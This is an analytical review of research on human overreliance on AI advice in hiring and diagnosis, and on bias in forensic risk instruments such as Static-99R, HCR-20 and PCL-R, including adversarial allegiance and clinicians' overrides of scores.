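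Even among participants who were warned, those with AI support did worse than those without it, getting about 6% of all 60 samples wrong compared with 3%. The AI's correct advice helped with one of the harder kinds of sample, but not enough to make up for its errors.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people from carrying the AI's bias into their own later work. Once the AI was off, the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never used it, but the warned group no longer did. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the third experiment doesn't establish that the warning protected people in this way.

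A more specific warning might have worked far better. All of the AI's errors were on one kind of sample, so a warning about that kind would have applied to every wrong recommendation.

### Checking more without choosing better

A warning can make people check more without improving their decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, with three planted errors per job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had missed. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

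All participants read basic instructions. One group also read how the AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that they should check all relevant information before deciding. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

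For the first job, people who read about errors opened an average of 15 detailed profile pages, compared with eight for those who received only basic instructions. For the second job, they spent about twice as long reading transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot (32 seconds compared with 15). Most other measures of checking did not differ significantly between the groups.

People who received the reminder of responsibility were more likely to agree that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible. But the reminder didn't significantly increase any measure of checking, including the software's records of what they opened and how long they spent on the dashboard. This seems to conflict with the finding by Skitka and colleagues that accountable people made fewer errors. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate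 them, so a reminder may add little.

Neither group chose significantly better applicants than the group with basic instructions. All three groups picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. The group that read about errors still rated its own decisions higher (4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale).

Participants who opened more profile pages tended to choose better applicants, but this may be because careful people do both. The warning may have failed to improve choices partly because people did the extra checking in the wrong place. For the second job, the significant increase was in reading chatbot transcripts, but only the profiles revealed the planted errors. People knew they should check but didn't know which applicants or pages to focus on.

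### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi and colleagues tested a case-specific signal in a randomised trial, posted as a preprint in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group received only the recommendations. The other group also received a nudge, a change in how information appears that is meant to influence a choice without restricting it.

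The nudge had two parts. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. The second was a numeric rating of each recommendation and a traffic light, both based on the average confidence of three language models. Qazi and colleagues' trial registration lists these as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the last of which also produced the recommendations. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

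Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in, using a registered scheme that covered the candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point difference between groups in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, although that trial used an older version of ChatGPT. The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

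The trial can't show which part of the nudge worked, the accuracy figure or the traffic light, because everyone in the treatment group received both. Separating their effects would require four groups, given the figure alone, the traffic light alone, both or neither. The experiments on general warnings suggest that an accuracy figure alone would do little, so the traffic light seems more likely to be responsible. But those experiments tested students and online volunteers, and physicians may respond differently.

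The overall gain also doesn't show whether physicians became less willing to accept correct advice. If the score weights all six cases equally, roughly the observed result could come from either a 15-point gain on the three flawed recommendations with no change on the three sound ones, or a 25-point gain on the flawed ones with a 10-point loss on the sound ones. In a clinic where ChatGPT is right 90% of the time, the first pattern would raise the average score by 1.5 points and the second would lower it by 6.5.

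### When the signal is wrong

A mistaken red light wastes the physician's time and may lead them to reject a correct recommendation, but a mistaken green light is more dangerous because it seems to confirm a wrong one.

The checking models are most likely to miss errors they would make themselves. Suppose ChatGPT mistakes a rare disease for a common infection because the texts it learned from seldom describe the rare disease. Other language models may have learned from similar texts and make the same mistake. If all three checkers are fully confident in the infection diagnosis, the light turns green. The physician then sees what looks like support from three independent sources, even though all three made the same mistake for the same reason.

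Agreement among checkers is more informative when their mistakes are independent. If three checkers each miss one error in five and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same error less than 1% of the time. If they always miss the same errors, all three will miss 20% of them, so the second and third checkers add nothing.

The trial's strict rule for green lights offers some protection, because a low rating from one model is enough to prevent a green light. But the ratings are averaged, so the light can still be orange despite that low rating. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 98%, 98% and 60% would average just over 85% and produce an orange light, as would three ratings of 99%.

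Planted errors may also make the checkers look better than they are. The researchers inserted these errors, and ChatGPT might well have given a different answer without the changes. GPT-5.1 may therefore detect that something is wrong when it rates the altered recommendation. It is less likely to flag its own errors, which are the ones that matter in a clinic.

An invented example shows how much this could reduce the benefit. Without a light, reviewers reject 30% of wrong recommendations. With a light that is either red or green, they reject 70% of wrong recommendations marked red and 10% of those marked green. The light normally turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations, but it always stays green when the checkers share the error.

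| Per 100 wrong recommendations | No light | No shared errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked red | – | 80 | 40 |
| Marked green | – | 20 | 60 |
| Rejected by the reviewer | 30 | 58 | 34 |

If f is the share of wrong recommendations marked red, then:

share of wrong recommendations rejected = 0.70f + 0.10(1 − f) = 0.10 + 0.60f

This exceeds the original 30% only if f is more than one third. In this example, the light therefore increases overreliance when the checkers share more than about 58% of the AI's errors. Below that point, the light is useful overall only if the reduction in overreliance outweighs the harm from red lights on correct recommendations.

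The assumption that a green light makes people less careful is plausible, because medical students in the prescribing experiment missed more unsafe medicines when the alert system failed to flag them than when they had no alerts. Qazi and colleagues planned to keep standard AI safety warnings on screen even with a green light, but the third experiment by Vicente and Matute gives little reason to rely on such warnings. A checker that uses different evidence, such as a drug database, should share fewer of the AI's errors than another language model reading the same case.

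### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

A system can also vary its support based on how much the user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had laypeople answer school science questions and doctors diagnose synthetic patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

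Srinivasan and Thomason calculated reliance using only the problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore gave people a supporting explanation when their trust was below 5 and a counter-explanation when it was above 8. A counter-explanation gives one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, without withdrawing the answer. After several experiments with a simulated AI, they tested the combination on 60 people who answered the science questions with help from Llama 3.1, a real language model.

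| | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The 9.4-point accuracy gain applies only when the person and the AI initially disagreed and trust was very high or low, so the gain over all decisions would be smaller. The comparison is also imperfect because explanations can change later trust ratings, so the high-trust moments in the two groups may involve different kinds of people and questions.

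The experiments with the simulated AI had broadly similar results. They also tested showing explanations on every problem, which worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate. When the AI was overconfident, constant counter-explanations left high-trust users worse off than no explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examine counter-explanations less closely when they see them every time.

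Making people wait ten seconds before giving their final answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high, even though the wait gave them no new information. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds. If people who saw a counter-explanation had to wait as long, some of its benefit may have come from the delay.

A user with a trust rating of 9 gets a counter-explanation whether the AI's recommendation is right or wrong, and has to judge whether the objection is a good one. This policy was reasonable in the experiments with the simulated AI, which was right only 64% or 71% of the time, close to the accuracy of people working alone (67% for laypeople and 74% for doctors). With an AI that is right 95% of the time, most counter-explanations would argue against correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much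 more accurate than the user.

The method also requires an estimate of how much the user trusts the AI, and few reviewers would want to rate their trust after every case. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of each session, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best estimates correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (r = 0.51), and none of the five reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

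Participants also learned the right answer after each problem, so they could adjust their trust to how often the AI had been right. A loan officer rarely gets such prompt feedback, so her trust may depend mostly on how often the AI agrees with her.

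## Structured risk instruments and the attitudes of the people who use them

Forensic psychologists have worked with structured aids for decades. Courts, prisons and hospitals ask them how likely someone is to be violent or to offend again, and the answer can decide whether that person goes free. By 2010 researchers had developed more than 400 structured risk instruments, as Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*. Evaluators may have strong feelings about the people they assess, so this field is a good place to look for attitudinal bias. This bias occurs when someone's standing attitudes or beliefs, as opposed to the facts of the case, influence a judgement.

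Most instruments are either actuarial or based on structured professional judgement. An actuarial instrument combines its items into a score by a fixed rule. In structured professional judgement, the instrument specifies the items, but the evaluator makes the final risk judgement.

### Static-99R, an actuarial instrument

Static-99R applies to adult men who have already faced a charge or conviction for a sex offence, and it estimates how likely they are to face another. *Static-99R Coding Rules* (Phenix, Fernandez and colleagues, 2017) sets out its ten items. The evaluator scores each item from the man's records and adds up the points. Most of the items concern who the victims were or what came before the most recent sex offence, which is called the index offence.

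The last column of the table shows the scores for John Smith, a fictional man from *‘He seems odd’* (2021), an experiment with mock jurors. Smith is 45 and has served five years in prison for raping a woman he knew. He has been married and has two children. At 18 he pleaded guilty to assault after a fight in a bar.

| Item | Possible points | John Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Age at release (18–34, 35–39, 40–59, 60 or over) | 1, 0, −1, −3 | −1 |
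| Never lived with an intimate partner for two years | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Conviction for non-sexual violence with the index offence | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for non-sexual violence | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Earlier sex offences | 0 to 3 | 0 |
| Four or more earlier sentencing dates | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Any conviction for a non-contact sex offence | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Any victim unrelated to him | 0 or 1 | 1 |
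| Any victim who was a stranger | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Any male victim | 0 or 1 | 0 |

By these rules his total seems to be 1, although the experimenters told their participants that it was 2. Totals range from −3 to 12, and both scores fall in the average band, which runs from 1 to 3. Scores of 6 or more are considered well above average. The evaluator then looks up how often men with the same score reoffended in earlier samples. Among men who scored 2, between 7.0% and 8.8% were charged with or convicted of a new sex offence within five years.

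The evaluator has almost no discretion once the facts are clear, but must first decide what the facts are. For example, a man may have an old conviction for trespassing at night, with no details in the police report. If he admits he was there as a voyeur, the evaluator can count it as a sex offence, which adds at least one point. For the three items about victims, the evaluator only has to think it more likely than not that an offence took place. The evaluator may also have to decide whether to believe a man who says he once lived with a girlfriend for two years.

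The rules remove discretion where many people would want it. A priest gets the point for never having lived with a partner, and so does a man who has spent most of his life in prison. Phenix and colleagues tell evaluators to follow the rules "even when strict adherence to the coding rules feels silly", because the published reoffending rates depend on everyone scoring the same way. Evaluators include other facts, such as a threat to harm the victim again, in the report beside the score, but must not adjust the score for them.

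A fixed procedure can also contain a mistake. The manual's one-page tally sheet appears to reverse the item about partners, giving the point to men who *have* lived with one. An evaluator who used the sheet without reading the rules would get a score that was off by one point.

Evaluators using Static-99 or its revised version usually agree. In one comparison of 1,973 case files, clinicians and researchers gave the same total for 63.6% of them and were within a point of each other for 91.8%. A one-point difference can change the risk category, since a 3 is average and a 4 is above average. Practice improves agreement. When 55 Californian corrections and probation officers scored the same 14 cases, agreement was 0.85 among experienced scorers and 0.71 among the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement is also lower between evaluators hired by opposing sides in court. Even high agreement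 doesn't rule out bias, because evaluators with the same attitudes may make the same biased judgement.

The score predicts reoffending moderately well. Its AUC, a measure of how well a score ranks people, is 0.69 to 0.70, which means that a randomly chosen man who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen man who didn't about 70% of the time. The AUC was 0.80 for supervision officers who completed every assessment the researchers asked for and 0.68 for officers who sent in incomplete packages. Phenix and colleagues conclude that commitment to the assessment improves prediction. That may be right, but the two groups could have differed in other ways, such as training or workload.

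### HCR-20 version 3, a professional-judgement instrument

The HCR-20 (Historical Clinical Risk Management-20) covers violence in general. Simon Fraser University, the developers' university, describes it on the *HCR-20 (Version 3)* page as the most commonly used violence risk instrument in the world. *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders* lists all 20 items, which form three scales.

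| Scale | Period | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The person's past | Violence, other antisocial behaviour, relationships, employment, substance use, major mental disorder, personality disorder, traumatic experiences, violent attitudes, response to treatment or supervision |
| Clinical | Last six months | Insight, violent thoughts or intent, symptoms of major mental disorder, instability, response to treatment or supervision |
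| Risk Management | Next six months | Professional services and plans, living situation, personal support, response to treatment or supervision, stress or coping |

An assessment with Version 3 of the HCR-20 has seven steps. The evaluator gathers information from files and interviews, then rates whether each item is present (no, possibly or partially, or yes). The third step, new in this version, is to rate how relevant each item is to this person's violence. *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013) lists the options for relevance as low, moderate and high, and the evaluator can omit an item. The evaluator then explains why the person has been violent, describes ways it could happen again, plans how to prevent it, and gives final judgements, such as whether violence is imminent. The evaluator does not use a formula to get from the ratings to those judgements.

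Local rules can reduce this freedom. *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women* describes one such rule in the prisons of Victoria, Australia. Clinicians there first complete only the Historical scale, using the woman's file. If she scores 8 or more out of 20, she then gets the full assessment, which usually includes an interview.

Evaluators first exercise discretion when they rate the items. Suppose two evaluators are assessing a man who is about to leave hospital and move in with his brother. One sees the brother as a source of support, while the other rates the living situation as a problem because the two men used to drink together. Both readings are consistent with the file. Researchers usually convert the ratings to numbers by scoring "no" as 0, "partially" as 1 and "yes" as 2, for a maximum of 40. If one evaluator chooses "yes" where the other chooses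 "partially" on five of the ten Clinical and Risk Management items, their totals will differ by five points even though they agree on every fact. Each of the three levels covers a wide range of cases, and Minoudis, Hart and colleagues (2025) have tried out more detailed presence ratings in a field study of 225 offenders.

The later steps leave even more to the evaluator, and researchers have studied them least. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* covers 191 studies of version 2, and 92% of them relied on adding up item scores, which isn't how evaluators are meant to reach a final judgement. None of the 21 studies of version 3 examined scenario planning or management.

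### Whether structure makes predictions more accurate

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that in all but one, fixed rules predicted about as well as clinicians or better. Courts were slower to doubt clinicians. In *Coble v. Texas*, a psychiatrist testified that a defendant was at high risk of reoffending, although he hadn't met the man in 18 years and used no instrument. The American Psychological Association told the US Supreme Court in 2011 that structured tools offered "a modest advantage over unstructured approaches". The court declined to hear the case, which left the death sentence in place.

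Viljoen and colleagues looked for the evidence behind this consensus and found nine systematic reviews, which concluded that structured judgements were better, but none of which compared instruments directly with unstructured judgement. Two thirds of the 46 underlying studies of unstructured judgement dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological limitations. Many used legal or administrative decisions in place of judgements of risk. A parole board might refuse to release a man because his crime was notorious, even though it considers him harmless, and such a study would count the refusal as a wrong prediction.

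Viljoen's group therefore began a new review restricted to direct comparisons, published online in 2024 as *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*. It covers 31 studies and 45,673 judgements. Total scores on the instruments predicted violent, sexual and any offending significantly better than unstructured judgements did. The advantage remained after the researchers allowed for risk of bias in the studies, and it held across populations, settings and ways of measuring outcomes. These results answer the main criticism of the older evidence. A statistically significant advantage may still be small, though. Even a well-studied instrument such as Static-99R has an AUC of about 0.70, so it will often rank two people in the wrong order.

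The result also applies to total scores. The Static-99R procedure ends with the total, but an HCR-20 evaluator then makes a judgement that may depart from it. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence for using a fixed list and adding up the ratings, but weaker evidence for the judgements evaluators make afterwards.

In 2020 Lin and colleagues found that risk instruments predicted reoffending clearly better than people who weren't told after each prediction whether they were right. They were repeating a well-known 2018 comparison that had seemed to show otherwise, in which Dressel and Farid found that people recruited online were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial instrument. The participants in the 2018 study did get this feedback after each of their 50 predictions, which practising evaluators seldom do.

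Risk scores can predict better and still contain a good deal of bias. Suppose a harsh evaluator adds three points to everyone she assesses. The order of her cases doesn't change, so her AUC is as high as before, but the extra points will push some people over a threshold, and they will lose their freedom because she, rather than someone else, assessed them.

### Jurors who saw a score

About 20 American states and the federal government can confine people indefinitely after they finish a prison sentence for a sex offence, if a court finds that they are likely to offend again. Jurors usually make this decision. In *'He seems odd'*, 427 people recruited online acted as jurors in John Smith's case.

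Half of the participants read that Smith had managed a bank for 20 years, volunteered at a homeless shelter and played the organ in church. The rest read that he had been a janitor for two months, that neighbours called him odd, and that he spent his free time watching television and playing games online. The two versions described the same crimes, but also differed in whether the victim and the public thought his sentence was fair. Participants estimated the chance that he would commit another sex offence, read his Static-99R report, and estimated it again.

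| Average estimate of reoffending | Favourable background | Unfavourable background |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Static-99R report | 40.9% | 55.1% |
| After the report | 23.2% | 27.9% |

The report brought both groups' estimates much closer to the 7.0–8.8% it gave for men with Smith's score. It also reduced the gap between the groups from 14.2 points to 4.7, which was no longer significant. The researchers take this as tentative evidence that an actuarial estimate can correct bias.

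The gap shrank but may not have disappeared. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference, calculated from the published averages, runs from about zero to nine points. The sample was large, so a real effect of a few points is quite possible.

It is also unclear which part of the report had the effect. The report gave Smith's own score, but it also included the general finding that between 5% and 15% of sex offenders in routine samples reoffend within five years. Before reading anything about the case, participants had guessed 66.3% on average. Learning that they were wrong by a factor of four or more could have lowered everyone's estimate and narrowed the gap without any instrument. A third group that read only the general rate would have settled this.

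Some of the background may have been relevant. The researchers chose facts with no proven link to sexual reoffending, but they concede that a man's work and relationships can matter in a full assessment, and the HCR-20 has an item for each. Jurors who thought the isolated janitor more dangerous may have wrongly applied to sex offences something that is true of violence in general.

How the report presented the risk probably mattered too. It gave the score in several forms, including a category and the number of men out of 100 who would reoffend. In a 2014 experiment by Scurich and Krauss, an expert described the risk only as moderate, and participants' estimates averaged nearly 74%, no different from those of people who heard no expert evidence on risk. In the same year, Varela and colleagues found that people rated an offender as more dangerous when they read "high risk" than when they read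 the corresponding 31.2% reoffending rate.

After reading the report, participants who had initially assumed that most sex offenders reoffend still gave Smith higher estimates. *Risk in the eye of the beholder* (Kamorowski, 2021), a doctoral thesis on a series of such studies, concludes that instruments may correct some kinds of bias but don't seem to eliminate those that come from existing beliefs and attitudes.

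Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thought, did not change how much the background affected people. However, the researchers had excluded 171 participants who failed attention checks, and those participants scored lower on the trait. With them included, people low in need for cognition gave significantly higher estimates after the report, so the main result may make the instrument look slightly better than it is.

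### Evaluators who produced a score

Evaluators produce the risk scores that jurors receive. *The Effect of Negative Media Exposure and Evaluators’ Attitudes Toward Offenders* tested 54 graduate students, clinicians and researchers with training in the HCR-20. Participants assessed a person who had killed two people, and the experimenters varied whether they saw negative publicity about the case. The publicity had no significant effect on any score or final judgement.

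Evaluators with more positive attitudes toward offenders gave lower total scores, lower ratings on the Clinical and Risk Management scales, and lower final ratings of the risk of imminent violence. It makes sense that the Clinical and Risk Management scales were the ones affected, because they concern a person's current state of mind and future circumstances, which require more interpretation than a record of past convictions.

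The experiment was too small to show that publicity has no effect. If the researchers split the participants evenly, each group had 27 people, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Smith's background shifted jurors' first estimates by about 0.6 standard deviations, and an experiment with 54 people would miss an effect of that size more than 40% of the time.

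The results don't establish that attitudes matter more than publicity. With 54 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be significant, which corresponds to a difference between groups of just over half a standard deviation. The experiment could have missed a true effect of publicity that large. Small experiments also tend to overestimate the effects they detect, and this one tested several scores and judgements, which made it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance.

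There is also direct evidence that context can affect HCR-20 scores. Murray, Charles and colleagues (2014) varied whether a description of an offender attributed his crime to his character or to his circumstances. People who read the character version gave him higher scores overall and on the Historical and Clinical scales. Murray and colleagues conclude that the instrument is open to this effect much as unaided judgement is. Using a detailed worksheet instead of a brief checklist made no difference.

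Palo Alto University's *Causal Attributions Influence Scores on the HCR-20* reports that the items most affected included previous violence, substance use problems and personality disorder. A higher rating for personality disorder might reflect a reasonable belief that a crime rooted in someone's character is more likely to happen again. A different rating for previous violence is harder to justify, since the reason for a crime doesn't change how many the person has committed. This result is also evidence that relying on the record doesn't protect the Historical scale from evaluators' attitudes. A file may state what happened, but the evaluator still has to decide whether it amounts to a "partial" problem or a definite one.

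### Attitudes and unaided judgements

Harper and Hicks (2022), in *The Effect of Attitudes Towards Individuals with Sexual Convictions*, asked 341 students and 186 professionals who work with sex offenders to judge a fictional offender's risk without using a risk instrument. Participants read about a man of 30, a woman of 30 or a boy of 16. In every version, the offender had posed as a child online, persuaded a ten-year-old to perform sexual acts on camera, and completed a treatment programme in prison.

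Harper and Hicks expected attitudes to predict the students' judgements but not the professionals', because they thought training and experience would protect professionals from this influence. The professionals had more positive attitudes overall, but in both groups, people with more negative attitudes saw more risk. The strength of this link did not differ significantly between the groups or with the offender's age or sex.

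Training and experience therefore don't seem to be enough to keep attitudes out of unaided judgements. The study can't show whether an instrument would do better, because it had no group that used one. It also can't show whose judgement was biased, because the offender was invented and had no true rate of reoffending to compare with people's answers. Professionals with very positive attitudes may have underestimated the danger.

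Part of the correlation could also come from asking people for the same opinion twice. One of the attitude questionnaire's 21 statements is that sex offenders who do well in prison or hospital should be let out on parole. Someone may disagree because they think such people remain dangerous, which is already a judgement of risk.

### Officers and young people of different races

Critics worry that risk instruments make racial inequalities worse. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American organisation that had supported their use before trial, withdrew its support in 2020 partly for this reason. In *Probation Officer Assessments of Risk When the Youth Look Different*, Munoz, Perrault and Vincent (2020) studied whether it mattered if the evaluator and the young person were of the same race. They analysed SAVRY assessments of 1,308 young people by 137 juvenile probation officers in five states.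 SAVRY is a professional-judgement instrument with 24 risk factors.

A racial match or mismatch did not affect the final risk level, but it did change how much weight officers gave five of the 24 factors in their overall opinion. Testing 24 factors at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one such result by chance, so some of the five effects are probably real. They may have cancelled each other out or been too small to change anyone's risk level.

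Munoz and colleagues are suitably cautious in treating this as a reason to investigate whether professional-judgement instruments could reduce racial bias. No officers in the study worked without SAVRY, so the study can't show that the instrument prevented bias. Comparing matched with unmatched pairs would also miss a bias that officers of every race shared, such as rating Black teenagers too harshly, because the officer's own race would make no difference. The study also didn't measure officers' attitudes, and an officer's race is a poor guide to them.

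### Does structure remove the effect of context but not of attitudes?

In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending* distinguishes between internal sources of bias, such as an evaluator's moral judgement of the offender, and external ones, such as which side is paying. Together, the experiments with jurors and HCR-20 users suggest that instruments correct for external influences but leave internal ones in place. This may be because a fixed list directs people away from gossip and press reports, but they still bring their attitudes to every item.

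The juror experiment supports only a weaker version of this rule. Before the Static-99R report, people's general beliefs about sex offenders had a correlation of 0.52 with their estimates for Smith. Afterwards, beliefs, background and need for cognition together explained 11.7% of the variation in estimates, so the correlation with beliefs can't have been higher than about 0.34. The comparison is approximate because the researchers analysed the later estimates on a logarithmic scale. The report reduced the influence of beliefs by at least a third and that of the background, which had been weaker to begin with, by about two thirds. Beliefs may have remained detectable largely because their initial influence was so strong.

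A mistaken belief also differs from an attitude. Someone who wrongly thinks that two thirds of sex offenders reoffend may change their mind when given the right figure, but someone who dislikes sex offenders can accept that figure and still want them locked up. The jurors were asked about their beliefs, while the HCR-20 users and Harper and Hicks's participants were asked about their attitudes.

The jurors and evaluators are also hard to compare because their tasks and instruments differed. The jurors read a score that someone else had calculated, so their beliefs could affect only how much they trusted it, whereas the evaluators' attitudes could affect the score itself. The jurors' instrument also requires little judgement, while the evaluators' requires a great deal. If the 54 evaluators had scored Static-99R, where most points depend on an official criminal record, their attitudes might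 have had hardly any effect. None of the experiments described here tested this.

The evidence for the two kinds of influence also differs. Experimenters decided at random who read about the odd janitor and who saw the publicity, so they can attribute any difference to what people read. Researchers only measured attitudes, without assigning them, so experience could explain both an evaluator's attitudes and her ratings. A psychologist who has spent years treating violent patients may think well of them and also know that many never offend again. Her lower risk ratings would correlate with her attitudes but could come from that knowledge. Harsh attitudes may likewise reflect bad experiences that taught an evaluator to recognise real warning signs.

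Testing whether structure weakens the influence of attitudes would require a larger experiment. Researchers would measure evaluators' attitudes, then randomly assign the evaluators to assess the same cases with or without an instrument. If the correlation between attitudes and judgements were 0.40 without the instrument and 0.20 with it, the experiment would need about 325 evaluators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring evaluators' experience and knowledge of reoffending rates would help rule out the other explanations, and using real cases with known outcomes would show whether the lenient or the harsh evaluators were more accurate.

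## How discretion returns after scoring

Someone still has to turn a risk instrument's score into a decision, and the evaluator's own views can affect both. Evaluators may score items in favour of the side that hired them, override the result, or complete the form and then ignore it.

### Scoring for the side that pays

In American trials over whether to confine a sex offender after his prison sentence, each side can hire an expert to assess him. Two experts who score the same man should roughly agree. In Texas cases, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues found that scores tended to favour the side that had hired the expert, a pattern known as adversarial allegiance. Court records can't show the cause. Working for one side may influence an expert, but lawyers may also choose experts who already tend to favour their side, or call only those whose findings help their case.

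*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) reports an experiment on the influence of the hiring side. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two instruments if they would later score case files for $100 each. Three weeks after the training, 108 of them returned. A lawyer briefed them for 15 minutes, telling a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution and the rest that he worked for the defence. Everyone then scored the same three main files, taken from old cases. The legal case was invented, but only four people guessed the truth.

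The two instruments were Static-99R and the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which rates psychopathic traits and gives a total out of 40. On all three main files, experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R totals about three points higher on average. In research settings, two raters scoring the same person come within two points of each other 92% of the time.

The largest difference in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%.

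The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts, as if each pair had met in court. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert gave a PCL-R total more than six points higher than the opposing expert's. Boccaccini said normal variation would produce such a gap in that direction less than 3% of the time. The usual threshold for concern is 30, so six points can matter a great deal to the person assessed.

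These results count against the idea that structured instruments remove the effect of context and leave only the effect of attitudes. The context here was who seemed to be paying, and it affected scores on both instruments. The experts' attitudes toward sex offenders were unrelated to the differences, but with only about 50 experts on each side, the researchers could easily have missed a weak relationship.

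### Judgement items and factual items

To score the PCL-R, an evaluator has to decide whether someone is glib or superficially charming, whereas Static-99R relies mainly on facts in a man's records. If evaluators' allegiance to the side they believe hired them works through interpretation, it should affect PCL-R scores more, and in one experiment it did. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them*, a 2013 blog post about the experiment, reports that the difference between the two sides' Static-99R scores was statistically significant in only one of four cases.

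Scores on the factual instrument, the Static-99R, also differed by side. In 18–20% of pairs, the prosecution's score was more than two standard errors above the defence's. Evaluators who use the instrument still have to settle disputed facts. The experiment compared two whole instruments that also differ in length and subject, so it can't show how much of the difference between them came from the need for judgement. But other research also suggests that the need for judgement matters. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) cites work by McAuliff and Arter on child sexual abuse cases, where allegiance appeared particularly when the evidence was ambiguous.

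Even with a fixed scoring rule, experts who agree on a score can disagree about what it means. The reoffending rate attached to a Static-99R score depends on which group of past offenders the evaluator uses for comparison, and rates are higher in samples that authorities had already selected as high-risk. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators by Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, in which those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting practices that conveyed the lowest possible risk, such as using rates from routine samples.

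The survey can't separate the effect of working for one side from the effect of choosing it. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, studied that choice among 206 forensic psychologists who worked where the death penalty was in force. Asked whose referrals they would accept in capital cases, 140 said either side or the court, 42 said nobody's, and 18 said the defence's but not the prosecution's. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence. The 18 who would work only for the defence side averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, compared with 3.3 among psychologists who would work for anyone.

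Attitudes can therefore affect a trial by influencing which experts are available to each side, even if they don't change how any expert scores a case. Neal measured only what psychologists said they would do, and 18 is a small group, but self-selection could well add to the allegiance effect in real trials.

### How often evaluators override a score

Some manuals let evaluators change the final risk level after scoring. In-Mind reports that evaluators overrode the level in 33–74% of cases involving sexual offences and 15–41% of other cases.

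The 33% figure matches a 2012 field study by Storey and colleagues, in which clinicians overrode the Static-99 result for 30 of the 91 men with enough information on file. All of these men had committed sexual offences, so the figures for other offences must come from another source. In-Mind also cites Schmidt and colleagues (2016) for these ranges, but that study covered young people with sexual and non-sexual offences and used a different instrument, the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory. The ranges are good evidence that overrides are common. But because they mix age groups and instruments, the difference between 33% and 74% may have little to do with the offences.

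For some types of offender, evaluators also raise the risk level more often than they lower it. One possible reason is fear of blame. If an evaluator rates a man as low risk and he attacks someone, the mistake is public, but nobody finds out that a man who stayed locked up would have been harmless. In the Static-99 field study, however, the split was fairly even, with 17 overrides upward and 13 downward.

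Overrides may also widen racial differences. In a 2012 study of youth detention decisions, cited in In-Mind, Chappell and colleagues found that African American youths were about 33% less likely than white youths to receive a downward override. Differences between their cases might explain part of this, but an option to show leniency is a poor safeguard if evaluators use it less for one group.

### What overrides do to accuracy

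Storey and colleagues followed 100 men for an average of 3.7 years after outpatient treatment. In that time, 18% reoffended, which they defined as any police investigation, charge or conviction for a sexual offence. Each step up the four risk categories multiplied the rate of reoffending by 1.87 with the clinicians' original scores, but by 1.62 with their adjusted ratings.

So few men reoffended that a difference of this size could be due to chance. Adding the adjusted ratings to the original scores also did not significantly improve prediction. The study is therefore better evidence that overrides did not help than that they did harm.

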